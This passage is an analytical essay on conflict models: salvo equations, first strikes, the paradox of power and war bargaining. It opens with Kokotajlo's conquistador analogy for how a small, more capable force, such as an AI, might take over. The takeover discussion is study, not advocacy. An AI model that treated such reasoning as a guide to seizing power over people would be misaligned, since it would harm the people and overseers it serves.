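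Kokotajlo warns in the post that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had read more history and still held this view.

The main objection is that disease helped the Spanish win. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* describes how smallpox killed thousands in the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, and left its army much weaker before Cortés took the city in 1521. In Peru, smallpox probably killed the emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths set off a civil war. Critics of the post add that Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas. Africans had long been exposed to the diseases that devastated the Americas.

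Kokotajlo answers that losing 90% of the population would still leave a region with 1,000 times as many people as the invading force. The critics think such a loss destroys far more than 90% of a state's power, because the chain of command and the food supply collapse too. Lanchester's laws give some support to both sides. A 90% fall in numbers cuts an army's strength by 90% under the linear law and by 99% under the square law, before counting any breakdown in command.

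Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and he took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511 without the help of disease. But he captured ports that his ships could attack one at a time, not large inland empires, and he failed to take Aden in 1513.

Local allies are an equally serious problem for the argument. Most of the soldiers on both sides in Mexico were indigenous. At the final siege of Tenochtitlan, Cortés had fewer than 1,000 Spaniards and tens of thousands of allies, many from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. A year earlier, the Aztecs had killed hundreds of Spaniards and driven the rest out of the city, despite Spanish steel, horses and guns. Before returning, Cortés gathered more allies and built boats to control the lake around the city, while smallpox weakened the defenders.

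A version of Kokotajlo's conclusion is compatible with this objection, because recruiting allies takes skill. A small group might gain control of a divided region by persuading some of its factions to fight the others. But the force that won, including its allies, was nowhere near 10,000 times smaller than its enemy, and the method depends on finding factions willing to join.

Three successes are also weak evidence about the odds without a count of the failures. Kokotajlo chose conquests close together in time and place partly because a run of three seemed unlikely to be luck. Other expeditions of the same period had similar weapons but ended in disaster. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland in Florida in 1528, and only four survived.

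## Salvo models and the value of detecting and striking first

Pizarro won at Cajamarca largely because he attacked people who were not ready to fight. A fleet armed with missiles can also win by striking before its enemy is ready, and salvo models can be used to calculate how much it gains by firing first.

Lanchester's laws describe continuous fire, in which each shot does a little damage and the two sides wear each other down. But a fleet can fire dozens of missiles at once, and a few hits can put a warship out of action, so a naval battle may be over after one salvo. Ships can also shoot down incoming missiles, which soldiers can't do with bullets. In the 1980s, Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, built a model that included both salvos and interception.

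Firing in salvoes rather than continuously matters only if each salvo does a lot of damage. In an example by Bradley Fiske, a fleet with a strength of 1,000 fights one with a strength of 500, and each salvo destroys enemy strength equal to 10% of the firing fleet's own. The larger fleet finishes with a strength of 841, compared with 866 under continuous fire.

### The salvo equations

Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, calculates the losses from one exchange of salvoes between fleets of A and B ships:

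A's losses = (sB × B − dA × A) / hA

B's losses = (sA × A − dB × B) / hB

Here s is the number of accurate missiles each ship fires (those that would hit if the target did nothing), d is the number of accurate enemy missiles each ship can stop, and h is the number of hits that put one ship out of action. A negative result means no losses, and no fleet can lose more ships than it has. Hughes counts ships as lost once they are out of action because they no longer pose a threat. Sinking them takes two to four times as much ordnance.

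Suppose each side has three ships, each ship fires three accurate missiles, and two hits put a ship out of action. If each ship can stop two missiles, each side stops six of the nine missiles fired at it and the other three hit, so each side loses 1.5 ships (half a ship means a ship at half strength). The table shows what happens if one side fires 10% more missiles.

| Missiles each ship can stop | Ships lost to an equal fleet | Ships lost to a fleet with 10% more missiles |
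|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.95 |
| 2.5 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 0 |

When each ship can stop two missiles, the 10% edge raises the enemy's losses by 30%, because the defences are fully occupied and every extra missile hits. When each ship can stop three, equal fleets do each other no harm, but a fleet with the 10% edge puts 0.45 of a ship out of action without losing anything. The edge is useless if the defences are much weaker or stronger than this. A small offensive edge therefore matters most near saturation, where slightly more missiles arrive than the defences can stop.

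An extra 10% in ships helps more than an extra 10% in missiles, because the additional ships also stop missiles and absorb hits. Suppose 33 ships fight 30, and each can stop two missiles. In the first exchange, the larger fleet loses 12 ships and the smaller one loses 19.5. That leaves 21 ships against 10.5, and the second exchange eliminates the smaller fleet without further losses to the larger one. The larger fleet keeps 64% of its ships, while the larger army under the square law keeps 42% of its soldiers.

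Hughes found that the number of ships was a fleet's most consistently valuable attribute. To match an enemy with twice as many ships, a fleet needs ships that can each fire twice as many missiles, stop twice as many and absorb twice as many hits as an enemy ship. He found no general rule for choosing among those three abilities, because the best choice varied from case to case.

The equations assume, not quite realistically, that a salvo spreads evenly over its targets and that the defences let nothing through until they are saturated. If each ship can stop three missiles but can protect only itself, nine missiles spread evenly over three ships do no damage. If the attacker instead aims five at one ship and four at another, two get through and put the first ship out of action, and one gets through and halves the strength of the second.

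### Firing first

If each ship in the example can stop only one missile, six of the nine missiles hit, enough to put all three ships out of action. Equal fleets that fire at the same moment destroy each other, but a fleet that fires first destroys the other and loses no ships.

A 10% advantage in numbers matters less than firing first. If a fleet of 33 such ships and a fleet of 30 fire at the same time, the larger fleet wins with 4.5 ships left. But if the smaller fleet fires first, those 4.5 ships can reply with only 13.5 missiles, and the smaller fleet stops them all because it can stop up to 30. If the two sides take turns firing after the first salvo, a fleet of 30 that fires first can beat as many as 43 ships.

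Extra firepower can't make up for firing second in these conditions, because ships that are out of action can't use their missiles. If a fleet of three ships had six missiles per ship instead of three, three ships with the usual three missiles each could still put all of them out of action by firing first. A fleet normally has to find the enemy first to fire first, so better scouting can be worth more than any number of extra missiles. Hughes notes that range matters too. A fleet whose missiles outrange the enemy's can stay out of danger if it reliably detects every approaching ship and its mission doesn't require it to come closer.

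In a fuller version of the model, Hughes multiplies each side's missiles by a scouting score between 0 and 1, and its defences by an alertness score. In the earlier case, where each ship can stop two missiles, poor scouting that wastes 20% of a salvo cuts the enemy's losses by 60%, from 1.5 ships to 0.6. If surprise instead halves the enemy's defences, the enemy loses all three ships.

### Carrier battles and other tests

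Hughes compared the model with the four big aircraft carrier battles of 1942, treating a carrier's aircraft as its salvo. The results fit a rule that each carrier's aircraft could put one enemy carrier out of action, after allowing for defences. The two navies sent 23 carriers into these battles and had 13 put out of action, counting a carrier once for each battle it fought.

Under this rule, if three carriers attack two before the two can launch their aircraft, they put both out of action and lose none. If the two attack first, only one of the three remains, and it can't win. If both sides attack at once, the larger force wins but loses two carriers, whereas under continuous fire it would lose the equivalent of only 0.76 of a carrier. By the Battle of the Marianas in 1944, American fighters and anti-aircraft guns had become so effective that the model fitted only if it subtracted their effect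 explicitly.

These checks use battles whose results Hughes already knew. Thomas Beall tested salvo and continuous-fire models on 14 battles of the two world wars and judged them a fair representation of what happened. But his inputs were the ships that fought, when they opened fire and how often they hit. Hughes accepts that nobody knows these inputs before a battle, so the model has almost no power to predict a particular one. He recommends it for comparing designs and tactics.

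There is even less evidence for missiles. Jeffrey Cares compared the equations with 275 battles in a naval wargame and found moderate differences, partly because ships in the game fired at the same targets by mistake. During the recent naval operation in the Red Sea, the Center for Maritime Strategy observed that nobody had yet tried a mass missile salvo against a fleet. It also noted that a Danish frigate had to leave the operation because its systems did not work together properly. The specifications of a ship's defences may therefore be a poor guide to how many missiles it would stop.

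### Salvoes with chance

*A Stochastic Salvo Model for Naval Surface Combat* (Armstrong, 2005) lets the number of accurate missiles, the number of interceptions and the damage from each hit vary at random. In one example, each ship fires eight missiles and has three interceptors, each with a 68% chance of working, and a ship can absorb three hits on average. A side wins if it destroys the whole enemy fleet and has ships left.

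With six ships on each side, Hughes's equations predict that both fleets are destroyed. Adding randomness gives each side a 19% chance of victory. With seven ships against six, the larger fleet is certain to win under the original equations but has a 67% chance of winning when randomness is added.

With a 10% advantage in numbers, 11 of these ships beat 10 about 52% of the time by Armstrong's formulas, the same as in the ratio form with m = 1. But the smaller fleet wins only 2% of the time. Both fleets are destroyed in 44% of battles, and both have survivors in the remaining 2%. A small edge therefore makes an outright loss to the weaker side very unlikely but does little to prevent mutual destruction.

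Firing first changes these odds far more than the extra ship does. If the fleet of 10 fires first, it destroys all 11 enemy ships 46% of the time. In most other cases, the surviving enemy ships have too few missiles to get through the smaller fleet's defences.

Armstrong and Powell (2005), in *A Stochastic Salvo Model Analysis of the Battle of the Coral Sea*, applied the same approach to the May 1942 carrier battle, in which both sides launched their aircraft at about the same time. They found that the same forces could have produced a wide range of results. The Americans would have gained by sending more carriers or by spreading out the ones they had, but would have done worse with more fighters and fewer bombers on each carrier. In a later version of the model, in which one side attacks before the other, striking first would have been worth more to the Americans than an additional carrier.

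### Drones and dispersal

Cheap drones make it easier to saturate a defence. Suppose a ship can stop 12 drones and two hits put it out of action. An attack by 12 drones does no damage, but 14 disable the ship. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) finds a similar threshold with a different kind of model, which simulates up to 2,066 attacking drones and 200 defending ones. As the number of defenders increases, the valuable target they protect goes from almost certain loss to almost certain survival over a narrow range. The number of defenders needed depends on how effective each side's weapons are and on which simplified model the researchers use, so a commander who is slightly wrong about either could have far too few.

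A fleet can also protect itself by spreading out. CIMSEC's *Distributed Maritime Operations* examines this strategy with the salvo equations. Suppose three ships that can each stop one missile sail far apart, and an enemy fleet of three finds only one of them. The enemy destroys that ship, but the other two can fire six missiles in reply and put 1.5 enemy ships out of action. If the three had sailed together, the first salvo would have destroyed them all. But scattered ships can't defend one another, so the strategy fails if the enemy finds them one after another.

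### When both sides gain by moving first

A large first-strike advantage can start a war that neither side wants. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of a homeowner with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

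Suppose each country values peace at 100, a war in which it strikes first at 90, and a war in which the enemy strikes first at 0. If both decide to attack, each has an even chance of striking first. Peace is the best outcome for both, yet attacking becomes the better choice for a country that sees more than an 18% chance that the other will attack. Both countries can make this calculation, so each may attack only because it thinks the other fears an attack. A country that expects to become weaker also has a reason to attack early, even if striking first gives no advantage.

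This danger doesn't require a capability gap. Two equal fleets face it if each can destroy the other in one salvo. Hughes calls the situation unstable when striking power is large compared with the number of hits a fleet can absorb, because the stronger side can then easily lose. His remedies are tougher ships or more of them. If a fleet can survive the first salvo and reply effectively, its enemy has less to gain by firing first.

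### Whether AI favours hiding or finding

The value of a first strike depends on whether the attacker can find its targets, and AI could help both the side that searches and the side that hides. Burdette and colleagues at RAND examined this competition in a 2026 report and advised the US military to use AI for deception. According to ScienceBlog, they expect the fog of war to persist and perhaps thicken.

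Their main reason is the prospect of "fog of war machines", a term that War on the Rocks had used in 2019 for automated systems that plan deception. Such a system could control large numbers of decoys, generate false radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. It might also show the enemy some real forces to make the false ones more convincing.

The salvo equations give a rough estimate of how much decoys help. Suppose three ships, each able to stop one missile and lost after two hits, sail with three decoys that the enemy can't distinguish from them. Half of the enemy's nine missiles go to the decoys. The defenders stop three of the other 4.5 and lose 0.75 ships instead of all three. If better AI lets the enemy aim 90% of its missiles at real ships, the defenders lose 2.55 ships. The balance between hiding and finding therefore depends largely on whether decoys still work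 against an enemy with good AI.

ScienceBlog reports two arguments from the RAND study that forces will still be able to hide from an enemy with advanced AI. The first is that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every case quickly. This argument is weakened by the fact that approximate methods work well on many NP-hard problems, and an attacker only needs to identify enough of the real targets. The second is that even a superintelligent AI can't analyse information it doesn't have. This argument is stronger, but it assumes that the hider can keep the revealing information from the enemy's sensors.

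Armies are already working on ways to deceive enemies who are trying to detect them. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes Chinese troops learning to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data to an enemy's AI. Simpler methods are still used in Ukraine. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) recalls making a fake radio call from a command post at Pokrovsk in January 2025, knowing that the Russians were listening.

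The United States used AI to combine intelligence and rank targets in its war on Iran, and struck more than 13,000 of them, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). That total is evidence of speed and scale, but we can't tell from it how many targets were decoys or how many real ones the Americans missed.

The stakes are highest for nuclear weapons. *AI and ISR*, a forum post about AI and military surveillance, argues that hidden submarines and mobile launchers deter attack because no enemy can find them all, and that AI might change this. An enemy would need to find them all. If it has an independent 90% chance of finding each of a country's 10 missile submarines, it has only a 35% chance of finding all 10. But the chances may not be independent, because one new kind of sensor could expose every submarine at once. A country can reduce that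 risk by also keeping some weapons on mobile launchers, which an enemy would have to find by other means.

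## Why the weaker side may fight harder: the paradox of power

In the models so far, the size of each side's forces is fixed. But countries choose how much of their wealth to spend on forces, and a poorer country may spend a larger share. In 1991 Jack Hirshleifer showed that this can completely cancel a richer rival's advantage, and he called the result the paradox of power.

### Hirshleifer's model

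Each side divides its resources between producing and fighting. In the equations, which Heley (2022) restates in *The Paradox of Power*, everything that the two sides produce goes into a common pool, and a ratio-form contest divides the pool between them. In the simplest version, each unit of resources that a side doesn't spend on fighting adds one unit to the pool. If the sides have resources R1 and R2 and spend F1 and F2 on fighting, the first side's share and income are

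p1 = F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m)

income1 = p1 × (R1 + R2 − F1 − F2)

As in other contests, p1 can also be a chance of winning the whole pool.

If the first side spends slightly more on fighting, its share rises by m × p1 × p2 / F1 for each extra unit. The extra unit also shrinks the pool by one, which costs the first side p1. At the best level of spending, the gain equals the loss. The same reasoning applies to the second side, so

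F1 = m × p2 × pool

F2 = m × p1 × pool

According to these equations, the side with the smaller share spends more. But in a ratio-form contest, the side with the smaller share is the one that spends less. Both can be true only if the two sides spend the same amount and split the pool equally. Setting both shares to one half gives

F1 = F2 = m/(m + 1) × average resources

A rich side and a poor side give up the same amount for each unit they spend on fighting, and both are fighting over the same pool. The richer side therefore puts all its extra resources into production, and the poorer side captures half of the extra output.

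Suppose the sides have resources of 150 and 50 units and m is 1. The average is 100, so each side spends 50 on fighting. The richer side produces 100 and the poorer side produces nothing. Each ends up with 50, so the poorer side has as much as it started with and the richer side has lost two thirds of its resources. In the 10% case, with resources of 110 and 100, each side spends 52.5 and receives 52.5.

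Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, show that spending stays the same if the fighting destroys part of the pool, because the destruction reduces the gains from an extra unit of fighting and an extra unit of production by the same proportion.

The richer side could win more often by spending more. At 150 against 50, raising its spending from 50 to 75 would increase its share from 50% to 60%. But the pool would shrink from 100 to 75, so its income would fall from 50 to 45. The paradox therefore depends on both sides caring about income rather than victory. A government that mainly wanted to keep a rival from winning might accept the lower income.

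### How decisiveness limits the paradox

The shares are equal only if the poorer side has enough resources to match what the richer side puts into fighting. Under Garfinkel and Skaperdas's condition, the richer side can have at most (2 + m)/m times the poorer side's resources. This limit is 3 when m is 1, 2 when m is 2, and 1.5 when m is 4. It falls because both sides put more into fighting when m is higher, so the poorer side runs out of resources at a smaller gap.

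Beyond the limit, the poorer side spends everything on fighting and the richer side outspends it. With resources of 180 and 20 and m at 1, the richer side spends about 43 and gets 68% of the pool. The poorer side still ends up with an income of about 43, more than twice what it started with.

| Resources | Richer side's share of resources | Its share of the pool, m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
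| 110 and 100 | 52% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 150 and 50 | 75% | 50% | 62% | 79% | 97% |
| 180 and 20 | 90% | 68% | 83% | 93% | 99% |

Hirshleifer called the case of equal shares the strong form of the paradox. The weak form requires only that the poorer side narrow the gap, so that the richer side's share of the pool is smaller than its share of resources. In this version of the model, the weak form holds at every resource ratio if m is 3 or less. When m is 4, a side with 75% of the resources gets 79% of the pool, so the gap widens. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith likewise conclude in *The Paradox of Power* that the gap widens only if conflict is decisive enough.

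In the 10% case, the shares stay equal until m exceeds 20. At m = 20, a side that spent 10% more on fighting would win 87% of the time, but both sides spend 100 units on it. That leaves a pool of 10, and each gets 5. Even when m is 48, high enough for 10% more effort to win 99% of the time, the richer side gets only about 73% of an even smaller pool. It spends only 2% more than its rival on fighting because spending more would leave it little to win.

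### Unequal skill

Hirshleifer's model assumes that both sides are equally good at fighting. Suppose they have equal resources, but each unit that one side spends on fighting is 10% more effective. The weaker fighter then spends more, which offsets most of the difference. The better fighter gets 51.2% of the pool when m is 1 and 52.3% when m is 20. If both had spent the same amount on fighting, the better fighter would have won 87% of the time when m is 20.

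A large difference in skill matters much more. If a side with 150 units is also ten times as effective at fighting as a side with 50, and m is 1, the larger side gets 82% of the pool but devotes only 23 units to fighting.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that the more productive side gets the smaller share, because each unit of resources it puts into fighting would have produced more output than the other side's would. If m is 1, a side that is four times as productive as its rival spends half as much on fighting and gets a third of the pool. A side that is only 10% more productive gets 48.8%. Garfinkel and Skaperdas compare this with the kings, lords and knights who owed their wealth to violence and not to their own production. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) still count this inverse relationship between productivity and reward among the main results of conflict economics.

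Strength is therefore ambiguous in these models. A country with 10% better soldiers gains slightly, one that is 10% richer gains nothing, and one with 10% more productive factories gets a smaller share.

### When each side needs the other's output

In the simplest version of the model, the two sides' outputs are interchangeable, so the poorer side can stop producing and live off what it seizes. Hirshleifer also allowed for outputs that are worth more together, as when two countries depend on each other's trade. If the sides put E1 and E2 into production, the pool is then proportional to

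(E1^(1/s) + E2^(1/s))^s

When s is 1, the pool is the simple sum of the two sides' output. With a higher s, each side's output adds more to the pool if the other side also produces. If s rises from 1 to 2, with m at 1 and resources of 150 and 50, the poorer side puts about 16 units into production instead of none. That leaves it about 34 for fighting, and the richer side gets 61% of the pool instead of half.

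Mutual dependence therefore weakens the strong form of the paradox. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, risk aversion also gives the side with more resources a better chance of winning than its opponent.

### Laboratory tests

*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested the model in 24 experiments with 279 participants, who divided their resources between production and conflict over repeated rounds. Some participants kept the same partner throughout, while others got a new one at random each round. The researchers compared the participants' choices with two predictions. In one, each side does what is best for itself given the other's choice, as in the calculations above. In the other, the two sides cooperate to produce a larger total income.

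The selfish prediction fitted far better, and the results supported the paradox. But participants fought somewhat less than predicted, especially when they kept the same partner. Their choices were further from the prediction in the sixteenth round than overall, which suggests that some were learning to cooperate. Cooperation of this kind doesn't necessarily give the richer side a larger share. In the 10% case with m at 1, if both sides halve their spending on fighting, they still split the pool equally, but each gets about 79 instead of 52.5.

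Later experiments found larger departures from the model. Clarke and Sopher (2017), in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, gave participants different endowments and contest success functions, and let them bargain before any fight. Most prepared too heavily for a fight, yet many compromised even when fighting would have earned them more. Overspending could undermine the paradox when the poorer side already spends everything, because that side can't match a richer one that spends too much.

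Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues extended the game in three ways to study what happens after a conflict and when the same people meet repeatedly. Repeated play greatly reduced spending on fighting because some groups stopped fighting, often after much conflict at the start. In games without repetition, letting the losers destroy resources could also reduce fighting, since it left the winner less to take.

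These experiments are good evidence that people respond to the incentives in Hirshleifer's model, but much weaker evidence about wars, because the experimenters created the common pool and set the rules for dividing it. Durham and colleagues cite Vietnam as a war in which a small country beat a larger one, but it doesn't fit the model closely, because the Vietnamese communists could never have seized most of what Americans produced. The communists may simply have cared more about the outcome than the Americans did.

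### When the richer side's wealth is out of reach

The paradox depends on the poorer side being able to seize what the richer side produces. It doesn't require the richer side to need anything from the poorer one, since at 150 against 50 the poorer side produces nothing and still gets half the pool.

Suppose the richer side's output is completely safe, and the two sides fight only over what the poorer side produces. With resources of 150 and 50 and m at 1, the poorer side spends about 14 units on fighting and the richer side about 9. By spending more, the poorer side keeps 62% of its own output, but it still ends up with only 22 units, while the richer side has 155. The ratio between them rises from three to one at the start to seven to one at the end.

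A contest over something that neither side produces, such as an oil field in disputed waters, falls between these two cases. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* show that, when m is 1 and the sides are equally skilled, each spends a quarter of the prize's value if it can afford to. Suppose countries with 1,000 and 100 units fight over a prize worth 100. Each spends 25, has an even chance of winning, and gains 25 on average. The richer country is still more than eight times as rich as the other, so the paradox applies to the prize but hardly affects total wealth.

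The poorer country can be a serious opponent in such a contest with few resources. If it has only 4 units, it spends them all, and the richer country's best response is to spend 16. The poorer country then wins 20% of the time, whether its rival has 100 units or 10,000, because a rival that cares only about its net gain has no reason to spend more than 16.

This changes when the prize is worth more than four times what either side has. Both sides then spend everything they can, and the richer side gets the full benefit of its resources. In the 10% case, the richer side's chance of winning is then the same as if neither side could choose how much to spend.

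A war in which the winner can eliminate the loser is often a contest of this kind, because the prize includes everything the winner will gain in later years. Hirshleifer's model covers a single period and leaves both sides in existence, so each has a reason to limit its spending on fighting. If the loser will cease to exist, both sides have little reason to save resources for production, and a poorer side can't fight harder than a richer one that is also using everything it has.

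### When the winner can reinvest

Repeating the contest can erase the richer side's lead. Suppose each side's income becomes its resources for the next round, and m is 1. A side that starts with 180 units against 20 gets a little over twice its rival's income in the first round. That is within the 3-to-1 limit, so the two sides get equal incomes in the second round. A 10% lead in resources disappears after one round at any value of m up to 20.

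When m is above 3, some leads grow instead. With m at 4, a lead shrinks from round to round if the resource ratio is below about 2.2 to 1 and grows if it is above that. A lead of 3 to 1 grows to 3.7 after one round, 4.9 after two and 7 after three. So when all output goes into the common pool, reinvestment gives the richer side a lasting advantage only if conflict is quite decisive and its lead is already large. If the richer side's output is safe, its lead grows even when m is 1. In the earlier example, the ratio rises from 3 to 7 in the first round and to about 16 in the second.

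The poorer side may also not survive long enough to catch up. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) argues that a balance between armed rivals lasts only if decisiveness (m) is low enough and every side's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. If that minimum is 30 units, a side that starts with 50 against 150 survives the first round when m is 2, with an income of about 32. When m is 4, it does not survive, because it gets only 17 while its rival gets 64.

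Fighting power can also accumulate, since weapons and armies last for years. In Papazyan's *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (2025), rivals build up power, and their chances of winning depend on the differences in power between them. Closely matched rivals keep investing because a little more power greatly changes their chances. A rival that is far behind gains so little from each extra unit that it loses much of its incentive to compete. This is nearly the reverse of Hirshleifer's paradox, in which the poorer side devotes a larger share of its resources to fighting.

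Much of the contrast comes from the choice of contest success function. Under the ratio form with m at 1, a side with very little power can nearly double its chance of winning by adding a small amount. Under the difference form, the same addition has almost no effect when the rival is far ahead. In Papazyan's model, small societies can remain equal if their members start with similar power, but in sufficiently large ones power always becomes concentrated among a few members.

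## Bargaining and concession when the gap is known

Fighting destroys resources, so two sides that know their chances of winning could both gain by settling before they fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders would ever fight if they could agree on the expected result and avoid the losses.

### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, and A wins with probability p, which could come from any contest success function. War costs A an amount cA and costs B an amount cB, measured as fractions of the territory's value. If A cares only about the average outcome, war is worth p − cA to A, so A will accept any larger share. War is worth 1 − p − cB to B, so B will accept any division in which A's share is less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer peace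 if A's share is between

p − cA and p + cB

The bargaining range is the set of splits that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is the total cost of the war, so it exists at any odds as long as fighting costs something. In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

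The table shows the range in the 10% case if war costs each side 0.1.

| Model | Stronger side's chance of winning | Bargaining range for its share |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio form, m = 1 | 52% | 42% to 62% |
| Ratio form, m = 5 | 62% | 52% to 72% |
| Ratio form, m = 20 | 87% | 77% to 97% |
| Lanchester's laws without chance | 100% | 90% to 100% |

If the two sides start with half the territory each, a 10% edge changes nothing when m is 1, because the stronger side would be worse off going to war. Its threats become credible once its chance of winning exceeds 60%, which happens when m is above about 4.3. The weaker side is then better off giving up some territory than fighting.

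At a 99% chance of winning, the stronger side gets at least 0.89 and the weaker side keeps at most 0.11. The weaker side would rather surrender everything than fight, since war is worth −0.09 to it. A large enough lead can therefore let the stronger side dominate through concessions, without a battle. In this model, a known gap determines the terms of the settlement but doesn't cause a war.

Of the 0.11, 0.1 comes from the cost that the weaker side can impose on the stronger side, and 0.01 from its own chance of victory. If war would cost the stronger side 0.5 instead of 0.1, the weaker side could keep up to 0.51. Slantchev's lecture notes *National Security Strategy* trace this idea to a 1958 RAND book, *Strategic Surrender*, which explained how a losing side can still extract concessions. A US senator apparently thought the book was defeatist, and Congress banned the use of public money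 to study surrender.

### Bluffing and misjudged odds

Bargaining can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. If both people in Fearon's example are sure of victory, each demands at least $80 of the $100. In general, no deal is possible if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1 plus the total cost of war.

Suppose each side in the 10% case believes it is the stronger one, and war again costs each of them 0.1. When m is 1, each puts its chance of winning at 52.4%. The estimates add up to 1.05, which is below 1.2, so the sides can still agree. When m is 5, the estimates add up to 1.23, and no division satisfies both. A steep win-probability curve can therefore make a small error about strength enough to prevent a settlement.

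Rational leaders could in principle correct such errors by sharing what they know, but Fearon argues that they have reasons to lie or keep quiet. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at 50%. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had revealed its plan of attack, it would have helped the Russians defeat it.

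A side can also misjudge how much its opponent is willing to suffer. Suppose A has a 52.4% chance of winning and war would cost A 0.1 of the stake, but A thinks the cost to B is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. A can safely demand 0.62 of the stake. If A demands 0.92, it expects B to be equally likely to concede or fight, so its average payoff is 0.67. A therefore makes the larger demand and accepts an even chance of war, although both sides agree about their relative strength.

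B could say that it will fight, but it would say so even if it were bluffing. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a state may have to do something that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising its army, and doing so can itself start a war.

Robert Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that private information is a poor explanation for long wars, because the two sides learn about each other as they fight. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Private information is also a poor explanation for the approach of the Second World War, because Britain became more willing to fight as it learned what Hitler wanted.

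### When power is about to shift

Powell puts more weight on commitment problems, in which both sides prefer some deal to war but cannot trust each other to keep it. This can happen when the prize can't be divided. Two claimants to a throne could draw lots with the same odds as a war and avoid the destruction, but the loser might fight anyway. A large advantage from surprise creates the same problem, because neither side can trust the other not to strike first.

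The most important case for a technological race is a shift in power. Suppose the disputed territory yields 1 a year, and war would permanently destroy a fraction d of this income. A's chance of winning is p this year, and will be p + Δ from next year on. If B fights now, its average income will be (1 − p)(1 − d) a year. If B waits, A will be able to get (p + Δ)(1 − d) by fighting, so B has to offer A that much and keeps the rest. If B is patient enough to ignore the single year before the shift, it attacks now when

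(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)

which simplifies to

Δ(1 − d) > d

B attacks if the shift in power, multiplied by 1 − d, is larger than d, where d is the fraction that war destroys. When d is 0.2, the shift has to exceed 25 percentage points. A rival that already has a 75% chance of winning can't gain more than that, so B no longer has this reason to attack, and the danger is greatest before the rival's lead opens up.

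In an example based on the 10% case with m at 1, the stronger side's chance of winning will rise from 52.4% to 90%. The territory yields 100 a year, and war would destroy 20% of that. The weaker side gets an average of 38 a year if it fights now, but eventually only 28 a year if it waits. The stronger side could let it have all 100 in the first year, but if the weaker side values each year 10% less than the one before, waiting is still worth only a steady 35 a year. The weaker side therefore attacks, although it will probably lose.

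Both sides would be better off if the rising side could commit to giving its rival 45 a year forever, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger. Fearon points out that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later, so it might attack even if it were sure that nobody would ever attack it.

Whether the declining side attacks depends on the speed of the shift as well as its size. If the same shift took place in two equal steps over two years, the rising side could give up its income for both years. Waiting would be worth 42 a year to the declining side, so it would not attack. The result also depends on who sets the terms. In these examples, the declining side makes the offers and keeps everything saved by avoiding war. With the same discounting, it attacks if the shift is larger than about 34 points. In Fearon's version, the rising side makes the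 demands and leaves the declining side no better off than if it fought, so a shift of about 9 points is enough to make it attack.

A rising state can sometimes prevent a rival's attack by limiting its own growth or giving up some of the sources of its strength to that rival. Under the old European practice of compensation, a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, and Fearon interprets the practice in this way.

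### Whether equals or unequals fight more

International relations scholars have long disagreed about whether a balance of power keeps the peace. Some argue that equally strong states deter each other, and others that a much weaker state gives in without a fight. In *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, Powell (1996) points out that as one state gets weaker, it becomes more willing to accept any given demand, but its rival also demands more.

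In Powell's model, the risk of war depends on the mismatch between each state's share of power and its share of the territory. Suppose two equally strong states hold 90% and 10% of a territory, and war would cost each of them the equivalent of 10% of its value. Each has an even chance of winning all of it, so war is worth 40% of the territory to the state that holds 10%, and that state will demand a large change. If one state has 90% of both the power and the territory, neither state can gain by fighting.

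The evidence on whether unequal power makes war less likely is mixed, and according to *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), there is still no consensus. *Dangerous Dyads*, which covers all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965, finds that wars were less likely when one state was overwhelmingly stronger. But sharing a border, lacking an alliance, and lacking advanced economies or democratic governments all mattered more. *Toward A General Understanding of Parity and War* reports that many studies of pairs of states link equality with war, while studies of the whole international system find no consistent pattern. *Gravitating toward War* finds that unequal pairs appear less prone to conflict, but that powerful states get into more conflicts, which works in the opposite direction.

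Unequal pairs therefore probably fight somewhat less, though the effect is uncertain. Inequality can still harm the weaker state, because a record of wars leaves out the concessions that state made to avoid them. Powell's model also suggests that a sudden change in relative strength is dangerous whether it makes two states more equal or less equal, because the existing division will no longer match their power.

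### States racing to superintelligence

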